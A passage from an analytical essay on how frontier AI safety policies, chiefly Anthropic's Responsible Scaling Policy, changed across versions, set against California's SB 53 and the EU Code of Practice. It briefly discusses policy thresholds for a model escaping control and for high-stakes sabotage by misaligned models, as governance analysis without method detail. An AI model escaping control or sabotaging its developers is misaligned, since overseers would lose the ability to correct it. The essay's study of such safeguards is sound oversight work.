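On either reading, the merger weakened clause A but didn't delete it, because even the loosest reading of "regularly" rules out stopping the tests. If the new clause had been "We may test models in use", the last row would fail as well.

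Whether a provision was preserved depends on the whole new policy, because text elsewhere may change what its counterpart requires. If a merger replaces clause A's requirement to test "every quarter" with one to test "regularly", it still preserves clause A as long as the new glossary defines "regularly" as "at least once a quarter". If a new clause lets the chief executive waive any test, the revision weakens clause A even if the words "every quarter" remain.

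When wording is open to interpretation, the reader should count only what it requires on the least demanding reasonable reading, because the developer may choose that reading when a test is inconvenient. The reader should apply the same rule to the old version, since applying it only to the new one would make almost any revision look weaker.

The verb often determines whether a moved provision counts as preserved, weakened or deleted. Zhu ranks obligations in four tiers, from strongest to weakest: "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of practice; "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to"; "may", "could" and "consider"; and "recommend" and "encourage". A developer that "may" test every quarter has promised nothing, whereas one that "aims to" has to try but can miss a test without breaking its word.

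The situation test is harsher than Zhu's coding in one of his calibration examples. A developer promised that red-teaming (testing by simulated attackers) would lead to updates of the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Zhu codes the commitment as weakened. Under the situation test it counts as deleted, because the new sentence never obliges the developer to update anything. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who finds "weakened" in a set of results should check whether any duty remains.

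Zhu treats list items after "including" as part of the rule and items after "for example" or "such as" as illustrations. If a developer promises to test for "serious risks, including cyberattacks" and later deletes the last two words, it has dropped a guaranteed test for cyberattacks. If the old text had "such as cyberattacks", Zhu would not count the deletion as a material change.

The test can't classify an old provision that only gave permission, because its list of situations is empty. It also doesn't measure what developers do, so the developer in the example may still be testing every quarter. And "weakened" covers both the loss of one rare case and the loss of nearly everything. Counting rows doesn't show how much was lost, because anyone can divide a situation into more rows. The reader should instead name the situations that were lost.

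A provision that becomes weaker in one respect counts as "weakened" even if it becomes stronger in another. If a developer introduces monthly tests for its most capable models but drops the quarterly tests for the others, the provision is marked "weakened", with a note about the improvement. Zhu follows the same rule and flags such changes as mixed.

### Who can hold the developer to it

A provision's standing is its place in the rules that make the developer answerable for it. To find out whether a move changed it, a reader can compare the old and new locations on five points. Suppose a developer copies the quarterly testing clause word for word from its framework into a security handbook:

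| | Framework | Security handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Binding language | "This policy sets out our commitments" | "This handbook offers guidance to staff" |
| Approval and amendment | The board approves changes | The head of security approves changes |
| Publication duty | Every version, with a changelog | None, though the current text is online |
| Breach reporting | To the board, and in a yearly public report | To the head of security |
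| Outside review | Once a year | None |

The situation test applies to both the destination and what remains of the framework. Here the words "we will test" were kept, but the handbook's opening line makes it unclear whether they are still a promise. Even if they are, the clause has lost standing on every other point.

The loss may make no difference on the day of the move, but it matters later, when the tests become expensive. The head of security can then change "every quarter" to "every year" without asking the board or telling the public. A reader who recorded only that the wording was identical would have missed that the move removed both requirements.

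A move can also raise a provision's standing in one respect and lower it in another. For example, a clause might gain a legal penalty but lose the board's oversight. There is no formula for deciding which change matters more, so the reader can record the standing as mixed and list the differences.

### Three views of a relocated commitment

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what to call a commitment that has left the framework for another document. One view is that the developer has preserved it:

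1. A commitment is an undertaking to do certain things in certain situations.
2. The document that records an undertaking is not part of the undertaking.
3. After the move, the developer has the same undertaking, recorded in a different document.
4. The developer has therefore preserved the commitment.

People usually think a promise still holds when it is moved to another binding document. If a landlord and tenant move the repair clause from the lease to a signed annex, the tenant can still demand repairs.

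But the comparison depends on a court enforcing the annex as readily as the lease. No court enforces most passages of a safety policy, so the framework's own procedures have to. Without them, saying that the developer has the same undertaking may mean only that it currently intends to keep testing. In that case, which document contains the provision matters more than the argument allows.

The opposite view is that the developer has deleted the commitment:

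1. A framework commitment differs from a statement of good intentions because the framework's approval rules, breach reports and reviews apply to it.
2. After the move, they no longer apply.
3. A provision to which they don't apply is not a framework commitment.
4. The developer has therefore deleted a framework commitment.

An auditor has good reason to see it this way, because checking compliance with the framework would have included the quarterly tests last year but would not include them this year.

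The argument would also wrongly count a commitment as deleted when a developer moved it into a document with stricter procedures or the force of law. "Deleted" will mislead most readers, who will assume that the developer no longer promises the tests anywhere. The argument fails outright if the framework requires the developer to follow the other document and applies the same procedures to it.

A third view makes relocation an outcome of its own:

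1. A move to another document can change what a provision requires, its standing, both or neither.
2. "Preserved" can hide a loss of standing, and "deleted" can hide a duty that survives.
3. A record of a revision should hide neither.
4. The record therefore needs a separate outcome for relocation.

Zhu's codebook takes this view. It counts a commitment as relocated if it survives only in a companion document or a non-binding recommendations section.

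The best objection to the label "relocated" is that it describes little more than where a provision went. It covers both a move into a recommendation that may bind nobody and a move into a compliance document that may expose the developer to a penalty. A provision can also lose detail when it moves, as when Anthropic's detailed plans for security audits became a general statement that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". When Zhu totals the results by direction, he adds relocations to weakenings and removals, so even a move that strengthened a commitment would count against the developer.

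The third view is the most useful, provided that the record lists the destination, the result of the situation test and the change in standing separately, rather than giving only a label. For example, "Moved to the compliance document; weakened; standing mixed" fits in one row of a table, and readers who prefer one of the other views can still apply that view.

### What California requires

The law can give a document standing that the developer's own rules do not. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

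The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from internal use. The company chooses its own standards and methods, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, but must then follow the framework it has written.

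A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The company must review the framework every year, but it has to publish and justify a change within 30 days only if the change is a "material modification".

The Act does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. A developer might therefore call a relocation mere reorganization and offer no justification. That would be hard to defend if the clause had moved out of the framework that the law requires the developer to follow, because breaking the clause would no longer breach the framework.

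It isn't always obvious which document is a company's frontier AI framework under the Act, which defines the term by content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a compliance document alongside their voluntary framework. A company can say which one it relies on, but someone could argue that the other also meets the definition. A reader should record the company's own designation without assuming that a document's title settles the question.

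The legal definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A promise to test for lesser harms may therefore have no legal force, even if the developer moves it into the legal document.

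The Act does less for breach reporting and outside review. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but a missed quarterly test doesn't count as one. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but the Act doesn't require an outside audit of whether the company follows the framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

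The Act gives those channels some support. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. It also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company that skips a test therefore can't safely claim to have run it, though it may be able to stay silent.

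The section on penalties has not changed since it was enacted, according to the 2026 text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, but much of its practical effect is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the Act. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports, so a document's standing may come to depend on more than one state's law.

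### What the EU Code requires

The EU's code of practice is voluntary. It "does not create legally binding obligations" of its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Companies that sign it use it to show that they meet duties the EU's AI Act already imposes, and companies that have not signed can show this in other ways.

Commitment 1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with the framework. It differs from SB 53 on several points that affect a moved provision:

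| | SB 53 | EU Code, Commitment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the framework | The public, with redactions where the Act allows them | The EU's AI Office, unredacted |
| Duty to follow it | A statutory duty with civil penalties | Signatories undertake to implement it |
| Which changes need an explanation | Material modifications | Every update |
| Form of the explanation | A public justification | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed |
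| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market, including any failures to follow the framework |

The Code is stronger on breaches because a signatory's review must cover each failure to follow the framework and why it happened. It is weaker on publication because Commitment 1 does not itself require the company to publish the framework. If a company moved a clause from its public policy to a framework that only the AI Office could read, a regulator would scrutinize it, but the public could no longer see it.

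The Code's changelog rule covers every update, so a signatory can't omit a relocation just because it considers the move immaterial. But the changelog entry doesn't have to identify each provision.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect.

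### When a legal document strengthens a promise

Suppose a developer has a voluntary framework and a separate document that it uses to comply with SB 53, and it moves the quarterly testing clause from the framework to the SB 53 document without changing a word. A missed test used to break a voluntary policy, but now it can lead to a lawsuit and a penalty. The developer must also publish a justification if it materially changes the clause. The move has strengthened the commitment on those points, so "deleted" would be a very poor description.

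The gain may be smaller than it looks. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under the rule, and the company pays it only if the Attorney General learns of the missed test and decides to sue. If the voluntary framework required board approval for changes and a yearly outside review of compliance, losing those two checks could matter more than gaining a penalty the state may never impose.

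Neither California's Act nor the EU Code requires a developer to keep the content of a promise. A developer can replace "every quarter" with "regularly" in its California framework if it publishes a justification, because the Act requires the developer to describe its approach but sets no interval for tests. The EU Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which might discourage a large step backwards, but the description of risk assessment need only be "high-level". The law makes the developer answerable for the current text, so a reader still has to compare it with the previous version.

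Promises outside the required documents can have legal consequences too. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. California is also suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, under unfair-competition and nuisance laws that predate SB 53. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. These are allegations, but they are a reason not to describe a promise as legally meaningless just because it is no longer in the framework.

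### Six destinations for one clause

Suppose "We will test every model in use every quarter" starts in a published framework with board approval, breach reports and yearly outside review. The results depend on where it goes:

| Destination | What the developer must do | Standing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another section of the framework, same words | The same | The same | Preserved |
| Recommendations: "Developers should test every model in use every quarter" | Nothing | No longer a promise | Relocated text, deleted commitment |
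| Compliance document, same words | The same for every model the document covers | Mixed | Relocated, and preserved or weakened |
| Usage policy for one chatbot | Test the models in that chatbot | Lower | Relocated and weakened |
| Unpublished internal document | Outsiders can't tell | Lower | No public counterpart |
| No document for a year, then a companion document | Nothing for a year, then the same | None for a year, then that of the new document | Deleted, later restored |

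Renumbering is the easy case, but it can change which other requirements apply to a provision. If the framework requires the company to report breaches of "sections 1 to 5" and the testing clause moves from that range to section 7, the company no longer has to report breaches of that clause, even though its wording is unchanged. The reader has to check the cross-references as well as the clause.

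The framework's approval and publication rules still apply to the clause in the recommendations section, but the clause no longer places a duty on the developer in particular. A separate promise, such as "We will follow these recommendations ourselves", would restore that duty, so the reader should look for one before recording a deletion.

How to classify a clause moved to the compliance document depends on which models that document covers. If it covers only models above SB 53's computing threshold, the clause no longer applies to smaller models, so the developer has weakened it. If it covers every model in use, the clause's content is intact and only its standing has changed. The product policy also leaves out models, those that the company uses internally or sells through other products, and the product team can probably amend it without going to the board.

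A provision moved to an internal document is the hardest to classify fairly. The company's engineers may follow the document more carefully than they followed the public framework, but outsiders can't apply the situation test to text they can't read. If the company says only that the rule "lives on internally", outsiders can't tell whether it still includes "every quarter". An accurate entry would be "no public counterpart; the developer reports an internal rule". If the company later publishes the text, the reader can replace that entry with the result of the test.

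### When the counterpart appears later

In the last row of the table, the right label depends on which versions are being compared. If the clause disappears in March and returns in a companion document the following March, the new policy required none of the four rounds of tests that the old one would have required in between. The clause is therefore "deleted" in the revision that removed it, even though a later document restored it. It can be "preserved" in a comparison between the old policy and the current set of documents, because it is in force today.

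Zhu had to decide how long after a policy revision another document could be published and still count as evidence that a provision had moved there. He did not consult OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework when tracing version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI published the governance framework thirteen months after version 2. For version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, he accepted companion documents as evidence of relocation but noted the uncertainty about timing.

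That uncertainty affects the security-audit commitment, because the companion text Zhu quotes dates from July 2026, five months after the rewrite, and Anthropic has withdrawn the versions from December 2025 and March 2026. If the sentence first appeared in July, Anthropic had no such public commitment in that document for five months. If it was already there in December, Anthropic didn't move the commitment in February but dropped the more detailed of two overlapping passages. The companion document's changelog lists no change to its security section, which makes the December date more likely but doesn't settle it.

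A document that predates the revision can therefore contain a provision's counterpart without being its destination, so calling the provision "relocated" is misleading. The situation test still works, since it depends only on what the developer must do after the revision. The standing test also works, because a promise that appeared in two documents and now appears in one has lost whatever protection the other document gave it.

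A workable rule is to compare the old framework with every public document in force on the day the new framework takes effect, and to record later documents separately with their dates. Where documents give both effective and publication dates, the effective date is better, because California allows up to 30 days between a material modification and its publication. The comparison requires the texts, so anyone planning one should save the companion documents as soon as a new framework appears.

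## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: where the old provisions went

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024 and again in February 2026, but it didn't publish a table either time showing where the old provisions went. The table below traces fourteen of them, using the policy texts, Anthropic's changelogs and the passages that Zhu quotes from his own tracing. For the period between the rewrites, it uses the wording of version 2.2, since the changelog lists only a few changes after version 2.0. The status column gives the result of the situation test. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

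| Old passage | New passage | Type of link | Status | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0 to 2.0** | | | | |
| AI Safety Levels for models and safeguards | AI Safety Levels for safeguards; Capability Thresholds for abilities | Split | A definition, with no duty of its own | Safeguards were already the main meaning |
| Containment measures | Security Standards | Renamed | Weakened | The changelog calls the change of scope a clarification |
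| Pause scaling or delay deployment if safeguards lag | Interim measures; a pause in training | Split | Weakened | Zhu's row has only the first link |
| Self-replication triggers ASL-3 safeguards | Autonomy checkpoint triggers more tests | Renamed | Weakened | – |
| Test after 4x compute and every three months | Test after 4x compute or six months | Kept | Weakened | – |
| **Version 2.0 to 2.1** | | | | |
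| One threshold for AI research | AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | Split | Preserved | Each level has its own safeguards |
| Define the next level's tests before training at this one | Review all thresholds when safeguards change | One-to-one | Weakened | A review may be a different kind of rule |
| **Version 2.2 to 3.0** | | | | |
| Pause training until security is adequate | Delay in two scenarios involving competitors | Split | Weakened | Were the old exceptions part of the promise? |
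| Delete weights if nothing else works | None | No counterpart | Deleted | – |
| Keep a list of capabilities to investigate | None | No counterpart | Deleted | Risk Reports must explain which risks they cover |
| Assess after 4x compute or six months | Risk Report every three to six months; off-cycle updates | Split | Weakened, with some gains | One trigger or two? |
| ASL-4 safeguards for the highest thresholds | Industry recommendations | Relocated | Deleted as a duty | Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4 |
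| CBRN thresholds | Chemical and biological thresholds | Renamed | Weakened | – |
| Plans for security audits | None in 3.0; a statement in a companion document | Uncertain | Weakened | Date of the new statement unknown |

Some of these rows are easy. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six after finishing one round of evaluations three days late, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In version 2.1, it said openly that it would no longer promise to define each level's tests in advance. Instead, it reviews its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, and it must check the upgraded model against any higher thresholds before deploying it. The new rule is weaker because Anthropic can now train a model at one level before the next level's tests exist.

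### New names in version 2.0

In version 1.0, Anthropic used "ASL-3" both for a set of safeguards and for any model dangerous enough to need them. Since version 2.0 the term has covered only the safeguards. The counterpart to the old definition of an ASL-3 model is therefore among the Capability Thresholds, and a search for "ASL-3" won't find it. The change was smaller than it looks, because a footnote in version 1.0 already reserved the term "primarily" for safety measures and called its use for models colloquial.

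Self-replication was one of the two abilities that defined an ASL-3 model in version 1.0, and a model that succeeded on half of a set of self-replication tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 replaced this trigger with a checkpoint rather than a threshold. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. At that point, Anthropic starts further tests, but commits only to "aim to have met" the ASL-3 Security Standard or come close. The critic who compared the self-replication definition with the new threshold for AI research would have found a clearer weakening than the one he alleged if he had compared it with the checkpoint. He should have done so, because the checkpoint is listed in Anthropic's changelog as the replacement.

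The same revision replaced "containment" with "security". Containment covered the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, including its escape by itself, while security covers theft and compromise by malicious actors. The narrower term made little difference at ASL-3, where version 1.0 had no containment measure aimed at escape. The change to the standard itself mattered more, because version 1.0 required Anthropic to make stealing an ASL-3 model's weights significantly expensive even for a state, and the later standard puts state programs that specifically target Anthropic out of scope.

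### The pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. Zhu pairs this with a passage on interim measures in version 2.0 and records the promise as weakened. Under that passage, if Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 requirements immediately, it would reduce the risk in the meantime, for instance by blocking some responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. These measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard, but they allowed a release that the old promise would have delayed.

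The promise has another counterpart in the same section of version 2.2. If a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic would not train equally capable models until it had implemented that standard, and would pause training if necessary. The changelog does not list this rule as an addition in 2.1 or 2.2, so the first rewrite seems to have split the pause, keeping it for training and replacing it with interim measures for deployment. Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, count the pause among the elements that versions 2.0 to 2.2 retained, which fits the part about training. Anthropic gave up part of the pause in 2024 and most of the rest in 2026, though someone who saw only Zhu's row might conclude that it abandoned the whole pause in 2024.

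In version 3.0, Anthropic put its remaining duties to delay in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Suppose Anthropic is developing such a model and its safeguards, including the ASL-3 Security Standard, are not ready:

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause | Delay until the safety case is strong or the lead is gone |
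| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements | No required delay |
| The evidence about competitors is unclear | Pause | No required delay |

Zhu's row lists only the first situation as the counterpart, but the second also includes a delay. The third is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic describes a world in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, and calls it likely enough to prepare for, in the introduction to version 3.0.

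The new duty also doesn't cover less capable models. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop training if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the ASL-3 Security Standard was not in place. By February 2026 this requirement had lost much of its practical effect, because Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Version 2.2 still required the company to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it, but version 3.0 has no such rule.

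How much Anthropic gave up depends partly on whether the old exceptions count as part of the original commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that Anthropic always stated in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The exception in version 2.2 for cases where competitors were less careful bears this out, although using it would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

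Version 1.0 fits the employee's claim less well. It allowed an exception only in extreme emergencies, and a footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as a reason to relax the safety level of Anthropic's own models. Even under version 2.2, Anthropic had to decide to use the exception. Under version 3.0, Anthropic needs no exception because the duty no longer exists.

Version 3.1 added a sentence on the same subject as the old duty to pause. In version 3.4, the wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Because this never requires a pause, it does not preserve the duty, although it looks like a partial restoration.

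### Provisions with no counterpart

The rule on deleting model weights became stronger before it disappeared. Under version 1.0, if a model passed the next safety level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider whether the danger justified deleting them. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it "will delete model weights" if no interim measure can make storing them safe enough, although it expected to need such steps rarely. Version 3.0 contains neither rule. Comparing version 1.0 directly with 3.0 would understate what Anthropic dropped in 2026, because it would show only the loss of a duty to consider deletion.

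The other deleted provision was a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but that Anthropic did not yet understand well enough to set thresholds for. The list had one entry, cyber operations, and Anthropic also promised to consult experts and run tests. The nearest passage in version 3.0 requires each Risk Report to give Anthropic's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic could meet that requirement without keeping a list or investigating anything on it, so "deleted" seems right. Cyber operations also has no row of its own in version 3.0's table of thresholds.

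### When Anthropic has to assess a model

Zhu matched the old trigger for a comprehensive assessment with the Risk Report now due every three to six months. The old trigger was fourfold growth in Effective Compute or six months' worth of other improvements.

Version 3.0 also has two triggers between reports. Anthropic must publish a discussion of a model's risks when it releases one that it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest report. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it is using internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any claim that the new policy misses a case has to survive both triggers. The following case does:

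1. On 1 March, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report.
2. On 1 April, a model in training passes four times the Effective Compute of the last model to have had a full assessment.
3. Training continues until November, and Anthropic neither releases the model nor puts it to use internally.

Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment of the model, ideally finished by about 1 May. Under version 3.0, the next Risk Report is due by 1 September but has to cover only models that Anthropic has deployed, publicly or internally. Because this model is not yet deployed, the report can omit it and neither off-cycle trigger applies. The new policy therefore requires no assessment of the model before November, although someone could steal its weights in June.

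The result depends on what "internally deployed" means. If it includes a model that engineers are trying out during training, the second trigger could apply, but only after Anthropic had judged the risks significant. The old compute trigger was a numerical threshold, so it did not require Anthropic to judge the risks first.

The new rule is stronger in other cases. Suppose Anthropic releases a model with three times the compute of the last one it assessed, two months after that assessment. Version 2.2 required no further testing. Under version 3.0, the model will appear in the next Risk Report, and Anthropic must publish a discussion on release if it judges the model significantly more capable. The provision counts as weakened because version 3.0 doesn't cover some cases that version 2.2 covered, but its entry should also mention the regular public reports.

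Anthropic has since narrowed the conditions under which an internal model triggers an off-cycle analysis. Under version 3.0, any risk in the policy's table of thresholds could trigger one, including help with biological weapons, but under version 3.4 only risks from misalignment or automated research can. Anthropic therefore need not publish an off-cycle analysis for an internal model that is unusually good at biology but no more dangerous in those two ways. This may be reasonable, since outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, but someone could still steal it. In the changelog entry for version 3.3, Anthropic says only that the update "refines our approach to off-cycle updates".

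### Safeguards that became recommendations

Under the highest thresholds in version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research needed at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect its weights against theft by states. For a model that could substantially help a state's weapons program, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 standards for both security and deployment, and planned to describe those standards later.

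Version 3.0 lists the corresponding safeguards in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. They include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the second-highest level on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following this column, so the safeguards are no longer a duty.

A neighbouring column sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. For a model that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the entry reads "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". Taken alone, this entry preserves the old standard in general terms, but according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no separate plans. The closest of those commitments is in the section on Risk Reports, where Anthropic promises to keep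 its safeguards in line with what a report describes, or else to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations".

If the column is binding, Anthropic may not let its ASL-3 protections weaken. If only the underlying rule is binding, Anthropic may let them weaken as long as it reports the change, though it also promises to make "a strong attempt" to avoid a lasting and significant increase in risk. The weaker reading is reasonable because a summary should not add obligations to the rule it summarizes, but most people who read "we will maintain" would expect a stronger commitment.

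The thresholds also became narrower. Version 2.2 covered CBRN weapons, but the equivalent rows in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological ones. The announcement post does not mention that the new rows omit radiological and nuclear weapons. The change is easy to miss because the first of the new definitions keeps much of the old wording, including the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

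### The threshold for AI research

Version 2.1 divided the threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could cause two years of progress, at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the higher level meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

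Version 3.0 has only one AI R&D threshold, "Automated R&D". It corresponds to AI R&D-5 because both test for two years of progress in one year. AI R&D-4 has no named successor. Besides ASL-3 security, AI R&D-4 required a documented case that Anthropic had identified the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

Version 3.0 includes a similar argument under a new threshold, "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", but as a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself promises only to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. This new duty is weaker, but it may apply sooner, because a model can reach the threshold through wide access and a moderate capacity for subterfuge, even if it couldn't replace a junior researcher.

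On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to establish with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models of this strength. Version 3.0, which does not include AI R&D-4, took effect two weeks later.

Anthropic has since redefined Automated R&D twice. Version 3.1 made clear that AI capabilities as a whole must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Under version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

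- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could take the place of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If normal progress is ninefold a year, double the rate means 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

If AI tools merely make up for a slowdown from other causes, the acceleration test is not met.

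Each new definition of this threshold also changes when other duties begin, even if Anthropic leaves the wording of those duties alone. The duties to delay and the duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report apply only to "highly capable" models, and a model is highly capable if it crosses this threshold.

### The security-audit clause

The hardest row concerns security audits. Under version 2.2, if a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to have plans for auditing its security program and reporting the findings to management. It expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat modeling, sample-based checks of its controls, and periodic tests by independent, widely recognized experts.

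Some passages in version 3.0 resemble version 2.2's audit clause but do not replace it. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Version 2.2 already contained this review alongside the audit clause, and a review of procedures need not test whether the security works. Risk Reports must discuss how effective the security measures are, but Anthropic's own staff write the reports. Outside reviewers assess a report's reasoning and redactions but do not have to test the controls it describes.

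Zhu at first recorded the clause as removed. Three repeat runs of the coding all pointed instead to the Frontier Compliance Framework, the companion document that Anthropic uses to meet legal requirements, and he changed the result to "relocated". The matching passage comes from version 2 of that document, dated 24 July 2026:

| Audit clause in version 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework, July 2026 |
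|---|---|
| Develop plans for audits | Testing and review take place "regularly" |
| Independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment | Independent review of security controls |
| Sample-based audit of whether controls work | Regular testing of controls |
| Broad tests by independent, renowned experts | Penetration testing (simulated break-ins), with no standard for the testers |
| Findings and repairs reported to management | "Insights" used to strengthen security |

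The new passage leaves out nearly all of the old detail. It also mentions "third party risk assessments", which in corporate security usually means checking the risks that suppliers pose. A program or a hurried reader could mistake this for the counterpart of the old independent checks, because the phrase sounds like outside auditing.

However, the old clause was weaker than its detail suggests. It required Anthropic to "develop plans", and introduced the independent checks and expert tests with "we expect". The new passage describes testing and review as current practice, and Zhu's scale of obligations ranks such descriptions alongside "must" and "will". On the least demanding reading, the old clause required only a plan, while the new one requires some regular testing and some independent review. The change is therefore mixed, and the entry "weakened" needs a note that the new verb is firmer.

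Whether the clause moved is a separate question. These are the relevant dates:

| Date | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2, with the audit clause | – |
| 19 December 2025 | Version 2.2 still in force | Version 1, text withdrawn |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0, without the clause | Version 1 still current |
| 2 March 2026 | Version 3.0 still in force | Version 1.1, text withdrawn |
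| 8 June 2026 | Version 3.3 in force | Version 1.2, text withdrawn |
| 24 July 2026 | Version 3.4 in force | Version 2, with the matching passage |

"Relocated" is a fair description if the passage first appeared in version 1.1 of the compliance framework, six days after the rewrite. The framework's changelog suggests that it first appeared in version 1, which would mean the two statements overlapped for about two months, but outsiders can't check the changelog against the withdrawn texts.

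In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic mentions the compliance framework only as part of how it meets legal requirements. It does not claim that the clause moved.

The public record therefore supports a longer entry than either of Zhu's labels: "No counterpart in version 3.0. A less detailed statement on testing and review in the Frontier Compliance Framework by July 2026; date of first appearance unknown." A saved copy of the December text would probably settle the matter. The surviving statement may have gained legal force under laws such as California's SB 53, but it is outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose changes Anthropic's board must approve.

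### Reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards and encouraging other companies to adopt similar frameworks. But the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Yet these tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

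Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards alone. RAND had described its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

These are reasons to think the changes were wise. The table stays the same whether or not a reader accepts them, or accepts Williams and Freund's conclusion that an honest policy is better than promises a company won't keep.

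Other disagreements are about which provisions match. Critics who regard the old pause as unconditional will find no real counterpart for it in version 3.0. The Anthropic employee, who thinks the pause always depended on what competitors did, can treat the new appendix as a more explicit form of the same rule. The employee concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Readers can see what changed by comparing the situations in which each version requires a delay, without first settling which description is right.

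There is a similar dispute over ASL-4. Version 2.2 made the ASL-4 Security Standard a minimum requirement for AI R&D-5 and stated what the standard had to achieve. The table should therefore include this requirement, even though Anthropic had not worked out how to meet it. Anthropic describes its higher safety levels as "largely undefined", which suggests that it had little to withdraw. Under Zhu's rules, the requirement's move to the recommendations counts as a weakening, whereas Anthropic emphasizes in its post that the policy still maps out what the whole industry should do.

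### Changes since version 3.0

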